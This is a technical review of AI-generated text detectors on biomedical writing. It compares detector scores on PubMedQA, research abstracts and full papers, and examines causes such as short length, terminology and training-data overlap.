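Medical answers from newer chat models are much harder to detect. The October 2026 test by Wang and colleagues covered text from five open chat models: two versions of OLMo 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Mistral Small 4. For each model, they collected 500 pairs of human and AI texts from six of their seven datasets, and 143 pairs from the seventh, a set of Wikipedia passages. They trimmed both texts in a pair to the same number of tokens so that a detector could not use length to tell them apart. For PubMedQA, they told the model to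 answer in about 30 words.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models when the detector had no information about the source. IRM, the only method in the table that is new here, compares a chat model's probabilities with those of the untuned model it was built from.

| Detector | News (XSum) | Stories | ELI5 | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
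| IRM | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RelPPR | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

PubMedQA was the hardest of the seven datasets for 12 of the 15 methods tested. RelPPR, the best method overall, ranked only seventh on it. Plain entropy, one of the oldest and simplest scores, did best at 0.70. This means that, given one human-written and one AI-written text, it ranks them in the wrong order three times in ten, which is far too often for judging a single paper.

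The 2023 results fit this pattern if low entropy, rather than high, is treated as a sign of AI writing. With that reversal, the entropy scores that Bao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 would be 0.56 on news, 0.63 on stories and 0.67 on PubMedQA. For ChatGPT, they would be 0.67, 0.81 and 0.72. Entropy was never an excellent detector in those tests, but its performance fell less on medical text than that of most other detectors.

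Fast-DetectGPT's 0.45 is worse than guessing, because it means that in a random pair of one human and one AI answer, the human answer gets the more machine-like score 55% of the time. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error would be only about 0.02 even for a single set of 500 pairs.

In principle, a user could reverse the rule and flag low scores instead, which would raise 0.45 to 0.55. That is still close to useless, and the same reversal would lower the detector's 0.65 on news to 0.35. The user would also need to know in advance to reverse the rule for this kind of text and these source models.

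Detectors still did worse on PubMedQA when the source model was known. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with four of the five models scoring their own text. IRM reached at least 0.94 on each of the other six datasets but only 0.68 on PubMedQA, the best result of any method there. Binoculars got 0.96 on news, 0.99 on stories and 0.67 on PubMedQA. DetectGPT's tie from 2023 therefore looks like a poor guide to how well white-box detection works on short medical answers from current models.

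### Do short answers or the question format explain the gap?

PubMedQA differs from the news and story datasets in format and length as well as subject. Its texts are answers to questions, and in the 2026 test they averaged about 33 tokens, compared with 170 to 183 for ELI5 and 200 for news and stories.

ELI5 also consists of questions and answers, so it helps show whether that format makes detection harder. Entropy, average log-probability and RelPPR all did better on ELI5 than on any other dataset, so the format cannot be what hurts them on PubMedQA. The format may matter more for detectors that use two models, since Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and IRM all had their second-worst results on ELI5, just ahead of PubMedQA.

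Length is a more serious rival explanation. For a rough estimate of its effect, suppose the scores of human and AI texts follow two bell curves of equal width. RelPPR's AUROC of 0.92 on news would then mean the curves' centres are 2.0 standard deviations apart. If every token contributes independent evidence, cutting the texts from 200 tokens to 33 would multiply this distance by √(33/200), or 0.41, leaving the centres 0.8 standard deviations apart and lowering the AUROC to 0.72.

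| Detector | News, 200 tokens | News, if cut to 33 tokens (estimate) | PubMedQA, about 33 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| RelPPR | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

On these estimates, length could explain all of the gap for entropy and most of the gap for average log-probability, but not the gaps for RelPPR or Fast-DetectGPT. The estimates probably exaggerate the effect of length, because some differences between texts, such as their topic, do not average out as a text gets longer. But short length may hurt RelPPR more than the formula predicts, since a text of 33 tokens can have at most 16 peaks.

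Wang and colleagues had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct write passages of about 40, 80 and 120 words for five of the datasets, leaving out ELI5 and PubMedQA. Every detector did worse on the shorter passages, but RelPPR outperformed the others at each length. On PubMedQA, where the texts were only a little shorter than 40 words, several simpler scores did better than RelPPR, so something besides length must have lowered its performance on the medical answers.

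Another of their results points the other way. When the same OLMo model received only the question, without an instruction to answer it in about 30 words, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.72 on PubMedQA, almost exactly its average over all seven datasets. That was lower than its score on news and stories (both 0.77) but higher than on ELI5 (0.68), even though the medical answers are much shorter. With the instruction, it scored between 0.47 and 0.57 on every dataset, and the gap was small mainly because the detector did badly on all of them.

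The cleanest test would be to cut news articles and ELI5 answers to 33 tokens and score them alongside the PubMedQA answers. Without that test, it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to biomedical writing itself. Some detectors probably do perform worse on biomedical writing, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

### Results on full research abstracts

The best detectors do much better on research abstracts than on PubMedQA answers, which are several times shorter. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tested detectors on RAID, a public benchmark with eight kinds of text and AI versions generated by eleven models. RAID's abstracts do not come from PubMed, so results on them are only a rough guide to performance on medical abstracts.

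Their own detector, Luminol-AIDetect, shuffles the sentences of a text and measures how much less predictable this makes it. They report error rates instead of AUROC:

| Detector | AI abstracts missed | AI news missed | Human abstracts flagged | Human news flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 15.3% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
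| Average log-probability | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Entropy | 20.3% | 20.1% | 21.6% | 22.5% |

Luminol-AIDetect did much worse on abstracts than on any other category. It missed 1.5% or fewer of the AI texts in each of the six categories other than news and abstracts. However, Binoculars missed the same share of abstracts as of news, and Fast-DetectGPT missed a far larger share of poems (13.4%) and Reddit posts (10.4%) than of abstracts. Entropy, the best method on recent models' PubMedQA answers, was among the worst here.

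La Cava and Tagarelli traced most of the AI-generated abstracts that Luminol-AIDetect missed to one family of source models, from the company Cohere. They also point to how hard abstracts are to read. Length does not explain the misses, since the human abstracts in the data used to set up the detector averaged 174 words, about the same as the Reddit posts (179), and it missed no AI-generated Reddit posts.

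The comparison with news changed again when the AI text was disguised using eleven tricks, such as swapping in synonyms or look-alike letters. On average, Luminol-AIDetect missed 28% of abstracts and 37% of news articles, and Binoculars missed 20% and 25%. Only Fast-DetectGPT did worse on abstracts, missing 32% against 25% for news.

Luminol-AIDetect's figures are somewhat optimistic because La Cava and Tagarelli chose one group of settings to minimise false positives and another to minimise missed AI texts, and the two groups differ for abstracts. A user has to pick one group, and so should not expect both the 0.2% and the 15.3%. The source models in RAID are also old, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the low error rates for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT may not hold for text from current models.

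High scores on scientific text can also come from how a benchmark was built. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents from six benchmarks. In several, the human texts kept the line breaks of the original PDFs, while each AI text was an unbroken block. On three collections from the preprint server arXiv, a simple classifier using only 27 surface features outperformed every detector they tested.

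Changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts reversed between 20% and 27% of one public detector's correct decisions. A detector that relies on line breaks could score very well on such a benchmark and fail on manuscripts that authors have pasted into a journal's submission form.

### When a model writes the question too

In the tests above, the question in each PubMedQA item came from a real paper and the model wrote only the answer. *AuthentiGPT* (Guo and Yu, 2023) instead compared 100 human-written items, each with its question, the abstract as context, and an answer, with 400 items from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The texts were therefore much longer than the usual PubMedQA answers. Half of the AI items were supposed to be rewritten versions of the human ones, and the rest were made up in the same style.

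The detector AuthentiGPT hides about 8% of the words in a text, has GPT-3.5 fill them in, and measures how close the result is in meaning to the original. It does this ten times and averages the scores. A close match suggests that a machine wrote the text. The threshold was set with 20 items from each group and tested on the other 80.

| Detector | AUROC | Human items correct | GPT-3.5 rewrites caught | GPT-4 rewrites caught | New GPT-3.5 items caught | New GPT-4 items caught |
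|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthentiGPT | 0.92 | 86% | 93% | 53% | 93% | 90% |
| Originality.AI | 0.91 | 89% | 85% | 99% | 75% | 97% |
| GPTZero | 0.80 | 99% | 51% | 14% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 0.72 | 53% | 93% | 80% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 0.58 | 19% | 99% | 93% | 95% | 100% |

AuthentiGPT's lead over Originality.AI, a commercial detector, is smaller than one standard error. Both wrongly flagged more than one in ten human items. GPTZero almost never did, but it caught only 14% of GPT-4's rewrites. Asking a chatbot whether a machine wrote the text worked badly, as GPT-4 wrongly flagged 81% of the human items.

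Guo and Yu tested only medical text, so these scores cannot show whether it is harder for detectors than other text. The examples they print also raise doubts about what the detectors were recognising. GPT-3.5 was supposed to rewrite an item about infants who faint in the bath, but produced one about an invented depression drug called WXY-19. If this happened with other items too, many of GPT-3.5's "rewrites" were new texts, which could explain why AuthentiGPT caught far more of them than of GPT-4's.

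The human example also has an odd answer, a stock sentence saying that, given the context, the answer to the question is yes. No researcher would end an abstract like that. If all the human items ended the same way, a detector could have identified many of them by that sentence alone.

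## Why is technical prose harder to classify?

No single cause accounts for the low scores on biomedical text. The best-supported cause is length, because short passages give a detector little evidence and PubMedQA answers are very short. Experiments also show that trained detectors do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on. Four other causes are plausible but have only indirect evidence: wording that leaves writers little choice, dense terminology, poor rewrites of medical sentences, and abstracts that were already in the scoring model's training data. Specialised language alone does not make detection hard, since legal documents were easier to classify than news in a large Chinese benchmark.

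### Short passages

A zero-shot detector typically adds up or averages a little evidence from each token, so more tokens should give a more reliable score. A few assumptions turn this into a formula. Suppose each token adds some amount to the score, and the average amount is higher by δ in AI-generated text than in human text. The amounts vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, which is the same for both kinds of text. Tokens are independent of one another, and both texts have L tokens. Then:

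1. The total scores of the AI text and the human text differ by Lδ on average.
2. Each total has a standard deviation of σ√L, because the variances of independent amounts add up.
3. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of σ√L × √2.
4. With enough tokens, this difference roughly follows a bell curve, and the AUROC is the chance that it is above zero.

This gives

AUROC = Φ(Lδ / (σ√L × √2)) = Φ(δ√L / (σ√2))

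where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. A detector that averages gets the same result, since both texts have the same length.

Here are some values for σ = 2 (the numbers are invented):

| Tokens | AUROC with δ = 0.2 | AUROC with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Halving the evidence per token lowers AUROC as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. A low AUROC could therefore come from a short text with strong evidence in each token or from a longer text with weak evidence. The only way to tell which is to vary the length while keeping the kind of text the same.

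Tokens in real text are not independent, because they share a topic. If the amounts from any two tokens had a correlation of just 0.01, the AUROC at 250 tokens would be 0.73 instead of 0.87, and no amount of extra text would raise it above 0.76.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved a more general result about the best possible detector. They measure the difference between human and AI text by the total variation distance *d*, the largest gap between the probabilities the two sources assign to any set of texts. For a single sample, the AUROC cannot exceed 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2, which is about 0.6 when *d* is 0.1. Sadasivan and colleagues had used this limit to argue that detection becomes impossible as AI text becomes more like human text.

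Chakraborty and colleagues replied that a user often has more than one sample. To reach an AUROC of ε with independent samples, the number required grows at least in proportion to

(1/*d*²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed, the same trade-off as in the formula for tokens. Raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the number. The theorem counts whole samples, such as sentences, and leaves out a constant, so an editor can't use it to calculate how long an abstract has to be. A second theorem covers sentences that depend on one another, as sentences on one topic do, and shows that more of them are needed. An abstract describes a single study, so its ten sentences probably provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

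Their experiments, which used news and Wikipedia passages but no biomedical text, agree with the theory. As the texts got longer, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. A simple classifier based on word counts improved from 0.73 to 0.97 when it had two texts from the same source instead of one.

Longer passages do not help every detector, though. When Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths, most methods did better on longer passages from ChatGPT. On GPT-4's stories, the trained detectors got worse as passages grew, while DetectGPT improved up to about 90 words and then declined. Fast-DetectGPT, which adds up evidence token by token as the formula assumes, improved steadily on both. Mitchell and colleagues also found that DetectGPT did worse on some long passages, possibly because the gap-filling model could not reliably fill more than 20 gaps at once.

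The PubMedQA texts in the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues were shorter than they had to be. They were trimmed to about 33 tokens, although the human conclusions probably average more than 40 words. With the invented values above, using 60 tokens instead of 33 would raise the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.71, so longer answers would help a little but not close the gap. A better test would cut whole abstracts to several lengths.

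### Nearly forced wording

Some technical phrases leave the writer almost no choice of words. After "coronary artery bypass", the next word is very likely to be "grafting" or "surgery", and after a drug's first syllables there may be only one way to finish its name. Such predictable text should reveal little about whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Suppose the scoring model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The expected log-probability is about −0.11, and the most likely word has a log-probability of −0.02. Choosing that word adds only 0.09 to the total in Fast-DetectGPT's score, while the standard deviation at that position is 0.64. The next table compares this with the more open choice between "lower", "reduced" and "smaller", whose probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

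| | Open choice | Nearly forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word adds | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Least likely word adds | −1.50 | −4.49 |
| Standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Average for text generated at temperature 0.8 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Estimated AUROC, 50 such positions | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Estimated AUROC, 250 such positions | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The estimates use the length formula and assume that human authors choose words in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities, so their average is zero. The lower temperature sharpens the distribution considerably when several words are plausible, but it raises a probability of 0.98 only to about 0.99.

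A specialist might not choose terms in proportion to their probabilities. A cardiologist who used the standard term every time would average +0.09 at these positions, slightly more than the machine's +0.06. If the cardiologist did this throughout a passage, the human text would look more machine-written than the AI text.

If forced wording were the main cause, scoring models should find the next token easier to predict in biomedical text than in news, and detectors should perform worst on the most predictable text. AUROCs can't test this because each one compares human with AI text within a single dataset and doesn't measure how predictable that dataset is overall. Researchers would need to report average entropy for each kind of text, and ideally recompute the detection scores without the most predictable tokens.

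The indirect evidence is mixed at best. In tests by Wang and colleagues, entropy was the most successful score on PubMedQA, with an AUROC of 0.67 when each source model scored its own text. If nearly every word were forced, entropy would be close to zero in both human and AI answers and could not separate them even this well.

A PubMedQA answer also reaches the detector without its question or the rest of the abstract. A scoring model given only "Our study indicated that preoperative" has little context for predicting the next word, "statin". In a full abstract, the drug and the condition named in the title would already have appeared several times. Forced wording should therefore be more common in whole abstracts than in isolated conclusions, yet the best detectors do much better on abstracts. The greater length of abstracts may outweigh this effect, but forced wording alone is a poor explanation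 for the especially low scores on PubMedQA.

### Dense terminology

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the fluctuations in entropy that their detector, RelPPR, measures. They write in their ethics statement that entropy fluctuates in human text full of specialised terms much as it does in machine text. They infer that technical authors face a higher risk of false accusations.

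One possible reason for this is that language models split rare words into several tokens. Suppose a model splits "cardiomyopathy" into "cardi", "omy" and "opathy". The entropy of its predictions may be high for the first piece and very low for the last. In a sentence with many such terms, entropy would rise and fall sharply whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The scores fit the claim up to a point. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using the peaks, and plain entropy shows what a detector can achieve without them:

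| Score | ELI5 | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks alone | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Peaks divided by average entropy (RelPPR) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Peaks minus average entropy | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Average entropy, with low values as the sign of AI | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Combining the peaks with entropy gave better results than entropy alone on the lay explanations in ELI5, but worse results on the medical answers. The peaks in human medical conclusions evidently do not differ from those in AI answers in the way RelPPR requires.

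That still doesn't show that terminology is responsible, because such short texts have few peaks to measure. Wang and colleagues plot the RelPPR scores of human and AI medical answers, but they do not relate the scores to the number of technical terms in each text. They also give no false positive rate for these answers, so the warning about false accusations is inferred from the overlap between the human and AI scores.

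Researchers could easily test this claim by checking whether human conclusions with more technical terms get higher RelPPR scores at the same length. They could also replace some of the terms with plain ones, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", and score each sentence again. Even a clear result would mainly explain RelPPR's failure, because Fast-DetectGPT does not measure peaks and still did worse than RelPPR on the same answers.

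La Cava and Tagarelli suggest that reading difficulty may help explain why Luminol-AIDetect, their sentence-shuffling detector, missed some abstracts. They measured it with the Flesch reading-ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer. Human abstracts scored between 20 and 25, lower than any other category of human text. Reading text at that level usually requires a graduate education.

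A mismatch in their data could also explain some of the misses. The GPT-3 abstracts used to set up the detector had a readability score of 37, so they were easier to read than the AI abstracts in the test, which were about as difficult as the human ones. Difficult language doesn't prevent detection in general, since Binoculars missed very few of the same abstracts.

### Poor rewrites of medical text

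Mitchell and colleagues attribute DetectGPT's drop on PubMedQA to T5's poor handling of medical sentences. T5 fills the gaps in DetectGPT's rewritten copies, and a clumsy rewrite lowers the probability of any passage, so even human text can look like a probability peak.

In an invented example, good rewrites lower the log-probability of an AI passage by 6 and that of a human passage by 0.5, and the standard deviation among the rewritten copies is 3. Dividing each drop by the standard deviation gives scores of 2.0 for the AI passage and about 0.2 for the human one. If bad rewrites lower both log-probabilities by a further 6 and double the standard deviation, the AI passage still scores 2.0, but the human passage scores about 1.1. A user who keeps the old threshold will then flag more human authors, and the two groups' scores will probably overlap more.

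The better results with larger versions of T5 support this explanation, but they come from 200 Wikipedia passages, not medical text. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning T5 on PubMed abstracts and running DetectGPT on PubMedQA again. If the explanation is right, the score on medical answers should rise more than the score on news.

Poor rewrites explain little of the gap between news and PubMedQA. On ChatGPT's text, the drop was almost as large for Fast-DetectGPT and average log-probability, which do not use rewrites, as for DetectGPT, which does. These drops are not perfectly comparable, because the detectors started from different levels.

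### Trained detectors on unfamiliar text

A trained detector will fail on biomedical writing if the features it has learned are missing or reversed there, even when the text contains plenty of other evidence of whether AI wrote it. If this is the cause, the detector's accuracy should also fall on any other unfamiliar kind of text, technical or not, and recover once developers add examples of that kind to its training data.

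OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier failed on German news, which is unfamiliar to it but not technical. This fits the first half of this prediction. Bao and colleagues compared Fast-DetectGPT with trained detectors on 200 texts from each dataset and source model. Fast-DetectGPT performed about as well as the trained detectors on English news and much better on PubMedQA and German text.

*C-HAT-Bench* trained one Chinese classifier separately on news, law, online questions and answers, encyclopedia articles and literature, then tested each version on all five. The version trained on news classified between 86% and 89% of texts correctly in each of the other four categories. The version trained on questions and answers averaged 80% on the other categories and only 62% on legal documents.

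The same legal documents were fairly easy or very hard for one classifier, depending on its training data. The percentages somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the developers chose each threshold using the labels of the test texts. But they did this for every version of the classifier, so it should not create such a large difference between versions.

A classifier doesn't always do best on the kind of text it was trained on. Another classifier in the benchmark was trained on pairs of human and ChatGPT answers, but had a higher AUROC on law (0.76) than on questions and answers (0.72). Developers therefore can't predict how well a classifier will transfer just from how similar two kinds of text seem to a reader.

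This explanation for poor results on technical text has the most direct experimental support. But it applies only to trained detectors, and zero-shot detectors also score lower on PubMedQA.

### Abstracts in the scoring model's training data

Zero-shot detectors may have the opposite problem, because their scoring models can be trained on too much biomedical text. Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo and GPT-J to score passages from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central articles. The Pile probably contains many of the conclusions in PubMedQA.

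Detectors can mistake memorised text, such as the US Constitution, for machine writing. A milder form of this effect could raise the scores of human abstracts that the model saw in training. In the length formula, suppose the average token scores 0.2 higher in AI text than in human text the model has never seen. If training on the human text raises its score by 0.1 per token, the difference halves and the AUROC at 250 tokens falls from 0.87 to 0.71.

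Research on membership inference gives the idea a theoretical basis. A membership inference attack tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest attack treats a high average log-probability as a sign of membership, just as the simplest zero-shot detector treats it as a sign of AI writing. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) describes further parallels. Some attacks compare the model's score with a second model's, as Binoculars does, and others examine the least probable tokens, because text the model has not seen should contain more improbable tokens.

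Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* that, as the amount of data grows, the same measure is optimal for detecting machine-written text and for detecting whether a model was trained on a text. When they compared methods from the two fields, a detector of AI text performed best at both tasks. A high score from such a detector can therefore mean that a machine wrote the passage or that the scoring model was trained on it.

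This makes the explanation plausible for PubMedQA but doesn't show how large the effect is. Training overlap is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Wikipedia is also a standard part of language models' training data, and detectors classified one set of Wikipedia passages well. RelPPR had an AUROC of 0.91 on those passages in the tests by Wang and colleagues, about the same as on news. When each source model scored its own text, Binoculars reached 0.95 on them and only 0.67 on PubMedQA. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia passages were much longer, which may have hidden some of the effect of training overlap.

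GPT-Neo and GPT-J would allow an unusually clean test of whether overlap with training data affects scores. Both were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020. Abstracts from 2021 and most of 2022 are too recent to be in it, and they predate ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022. Researchers could compare the scores these abstracts receive with those of abstracts from 2018 and 2019 on similar topics and of equal length. If overlap matters, the older abstracts should look more machine-written. The test is harder with newer scoring models because many abstracts published after their training ended may contain AI-assisted writing.

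### Legal documents are easier to classify

Court documents were usually the easiest texts to classify in C-HAT-Bench, so specialised language does not always make detection harder. The benchmark has 5,000 human-written Chinese texts, 1,000 from each of its five categories, and about 240,000 AI versions from six models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models continued a human opening, filled gaps in human text, rewrote human text, or wrote a new text from a brief.

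The developers ran ten zero-shot detectors and seven trained ones on text from four writing tasks. For every task, both groups had their highest median AUROC on legal text.

Results for individual detectors vary more. The table averages each detector's AUROC over the four tasks, so each average combines results for AI-generated and AI-edited text. SpecDetect is a zero-shot method that measures how strongly log-probability fluctuates through a passage, while ReMoDetect and BLOOMZ-3B are trained detectors. Entropy is scored here so that low values indicate AI writing.

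| Detector | Law | News | Encyclopedia | Questions and answers | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDetect | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Average log-probability | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Binoculars | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
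| BLOOMZ-3B | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

With entropy scored this way, nine of the ten zero-shot detectors did best on law. The exception, Binoculars, did only slightly better on literature. Just three of the seven trained detectors did best on law, as one would expect if their results depend heavily on training data.

Length cannot explain the advantage, because the human texts average between 1,224 and 1,296 characters in every category, and the legal ones average 1,255. This makes the comparison between subjects much fairer than one between a 33-token medical answer and a 200-token news article.

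The benchmark's developers suggest that the fixed vocabulary and structure of legal writing make a model's deviations easier to spot. Wang and colleagues argue nearly the reverse for medicine, saying that specialised terms make human writing resemble machine text. Neither team tested its explanation, and both could be right about their own material. Chinese court documents and English medical conclusions differ in language, length and purpose, so the legal results do not show that biomedical text is easy to classify.

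Another possibility is that the legal texts are easy to classify because of their details. The developers kept the case numbers, dates and references to statutes in the human documents. A scoring model can seldom predict such details, so they lower the probability it assigns to the human text. A model writing from a short brief may leave many of them out. With PubMedQA, however, detector researchers discard the part of the abstract that contains most of a study's numbers. If details help, detectors should do better on an abstract's methods and results than on an equally long piece of its conclusion.

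## How well do trained detectors do on biomedical abstracts and papers?

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human-written biomedical text as AI-written. How much AI text they catch is less certain, because it depends heavily on which model wrote the text and what material it was given. In one test, Pangram detected every section that three recent chatbots wrote for biomedical papers. In another, it missed about a third of the scientific abstracts that 23 models had rewritten.

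Older trained classifiers did much worse. OpenAI's RoBERTa detectors had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.71 on PubMedQA. This is only a rough comparison, because the newer tests use whole abstracts, introductions or papers, which are far longer than PubMedQA's short answers. None of the newer tests measures how well Pangram does on a sentence or two.

### Pangram on full biomedical papers

*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, a January 2026 paper by the biologist Richard She, tested Pangram on papers from 13 journals, including *Nature*, *Cell*, *eLife* and *Nucleic Acids Research*. The first part used 1,000 randomly chosen papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any flag would almost certainly be a false alarm.

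Pangram classified all 1,000 full papers as fully human-written, and no window of text had an AI probability above 50%. A detector has many chances to make a mistake in a full paper, so this is stronger evidence than the same result on 1,000 abstracts would be.

Zero flags in 1,000 papers does not mean that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the papers are independent, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − *p*)^1000:

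| True false positive rate | Chance of no flags in 1,000 papers |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.004% |

A detector that wrongly flags three papers in every 1,000 would still pass this test without an error about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out false-positive rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. If a detector flags none of *n* human-written texts, the upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is no higher than about 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 papers without a flag. Pangram Labs reports a rate of 0.004% for version 4 of its detector, according to *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in mathematical writing. Confirming that figure in the same way would take about 75,000 papers.

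To find out how much AI text Pangram catches, Richard She took 10 of the 2021 papers, deleted the abstract, introduction or discussion, and had a chatbot write the missing section with the rest of the paper in its prompt. The chatbot therefore had the study's results, unlike the models that wrote the AI answers for PubMedQA. The table shows how many sections Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated.

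| Source model | Abstracts | Introductions | Discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI had released ChatGPT 5.1 on November 12, 2025, and Pangram's developers had not yet fully added its writing to the training data. Pangram flagged most of the windows in the two introductions and one discussion that fell short, so a looser rule would have caught them. A looser rule would not help with a missed abstract, which has only one window.

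Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate. Catching 7 abstracts out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. Even catching 10 out of 10 is compatible with missing a quarter of such abstracts. The perfect scores for three models add some confidence, but the models wrote sections for the same ten papers, so the 90 texts are not 90 independent trials.

In the last part of the study, Pangram flagged at least one window in 12.4% of 5,077 papers from 2025, or about 630 papers, after flagging almost nothing in papers from 2022 to 2024. At 0.3%, the highest false alarm rate compatible with the 2021 result, only about 15 of these would be false alarms. Nearly all the rest must reflect a real change in how the papers were written, unless human authors have themselves begun to write like chatbots.

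Most of the flagged papers had only a few AI passages. In the most selective journals, these were almost always near the end of the paper, often in a section on the study's limitations. Six papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none disclosed it. Richard She then checked 18 other 2025 papers by those papers' senior authors, and Pangram classified only two as fully human-written. Random errors would not cluster by author, but errors caused by a laboratory's writing style would, so the clustering alone doesn't prove that the flags are right.

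The share of flagged papers also varied by country, from 7.4% for US institutions to 26% for Chinese and 32% for South Korean ones. Researchers who write in a second language may use chatbots more. The detector could also be misclassifying their English as AI text, but the 2021 papers make this unlikely because none of them were flagged. The study does not break those papers down by country, but if at least 100 came from China, the lack of flags would rule out a false positive rate above about 3% for Chinese papers.

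The study leaves out Methods sections, references, tables and figure legends. Methods sections are full of standard phrases, which might cause more false alarms, and authors may use AI to write them. The lack of false alarms on 2021 papers and the 12.4% figure therefore don't apply directly to a complete manuscript that an editor uploads. The 12.4% is also far below the majority reported in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), which covers about 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central. This gap may mean that Pangram misses much of the lighter AI assistance.

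### False alarms on medical text

Earlier tests of commercial detectors on medical text were less reassuring. *Recent Trend in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biomedical Publishing* (Miller, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) tested Originality.AI on abstracts of randomised trials. The detector caught all 60 that ChatGPT had written, but also flagged 3 of 60 real abstracts from the 1980s, a false positive rate of 5%. Human reviewers in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* recognised only 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts.

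The same software then flagged 21.7% of trial abstracts from the first half of 2020, before OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users. Miller and colleagues suggested that authors and copy editors were already using grammar checkers and similar AI tools, but false alarms seem at least as likely an explanation. Few abstracts from the 1980s had the labelled sections of modern ones, while half of ChatGPT's 60 did, so a detector could do well on the old abstracts and still mistake many recent ones for AI text.

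*AI vs academia* (2024), a study in *Accountability in Research*, compared 100 human-written articles on behavioural health and psychiatry with 100 texts by ChatGPT and 100 by Claude. The human articles came from a more suitable period, 2016 to 2018. A free detector attributed a median of 27.2% of the human-written text to AI. Originality.AI did better but had trouble detecting Claude's writing. The print issue is dated October 2025, but the article went online in March 2024, so the chatbots and detectors it tested are at least that old.

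Results for full articles are better. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.AI on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. The software estimates the probability that more than 10% of an article is AI-generated, and flags the article if that probability exceeds 0.5. Before generative AI became popular, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles a month, and 2.2% is about four articles in an average month.

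Free detectors remain inconsistent. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, planned to test four of them on introductions from two healthcare simulation journals. They dropped GPTZero after a pilot because it often rated human text as mainly AI-generated. In a 2026 test by the research organisation Epoch AI, however, GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, including 165 from scientific papers. The pilot used only five articles, and the two teams probably used different versions of the software.

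The other three detectors in the medical study gave each introduction a score from 0 to 100 for the share of AI text. These are the averages over 30 introductions of 500 to 600 words:

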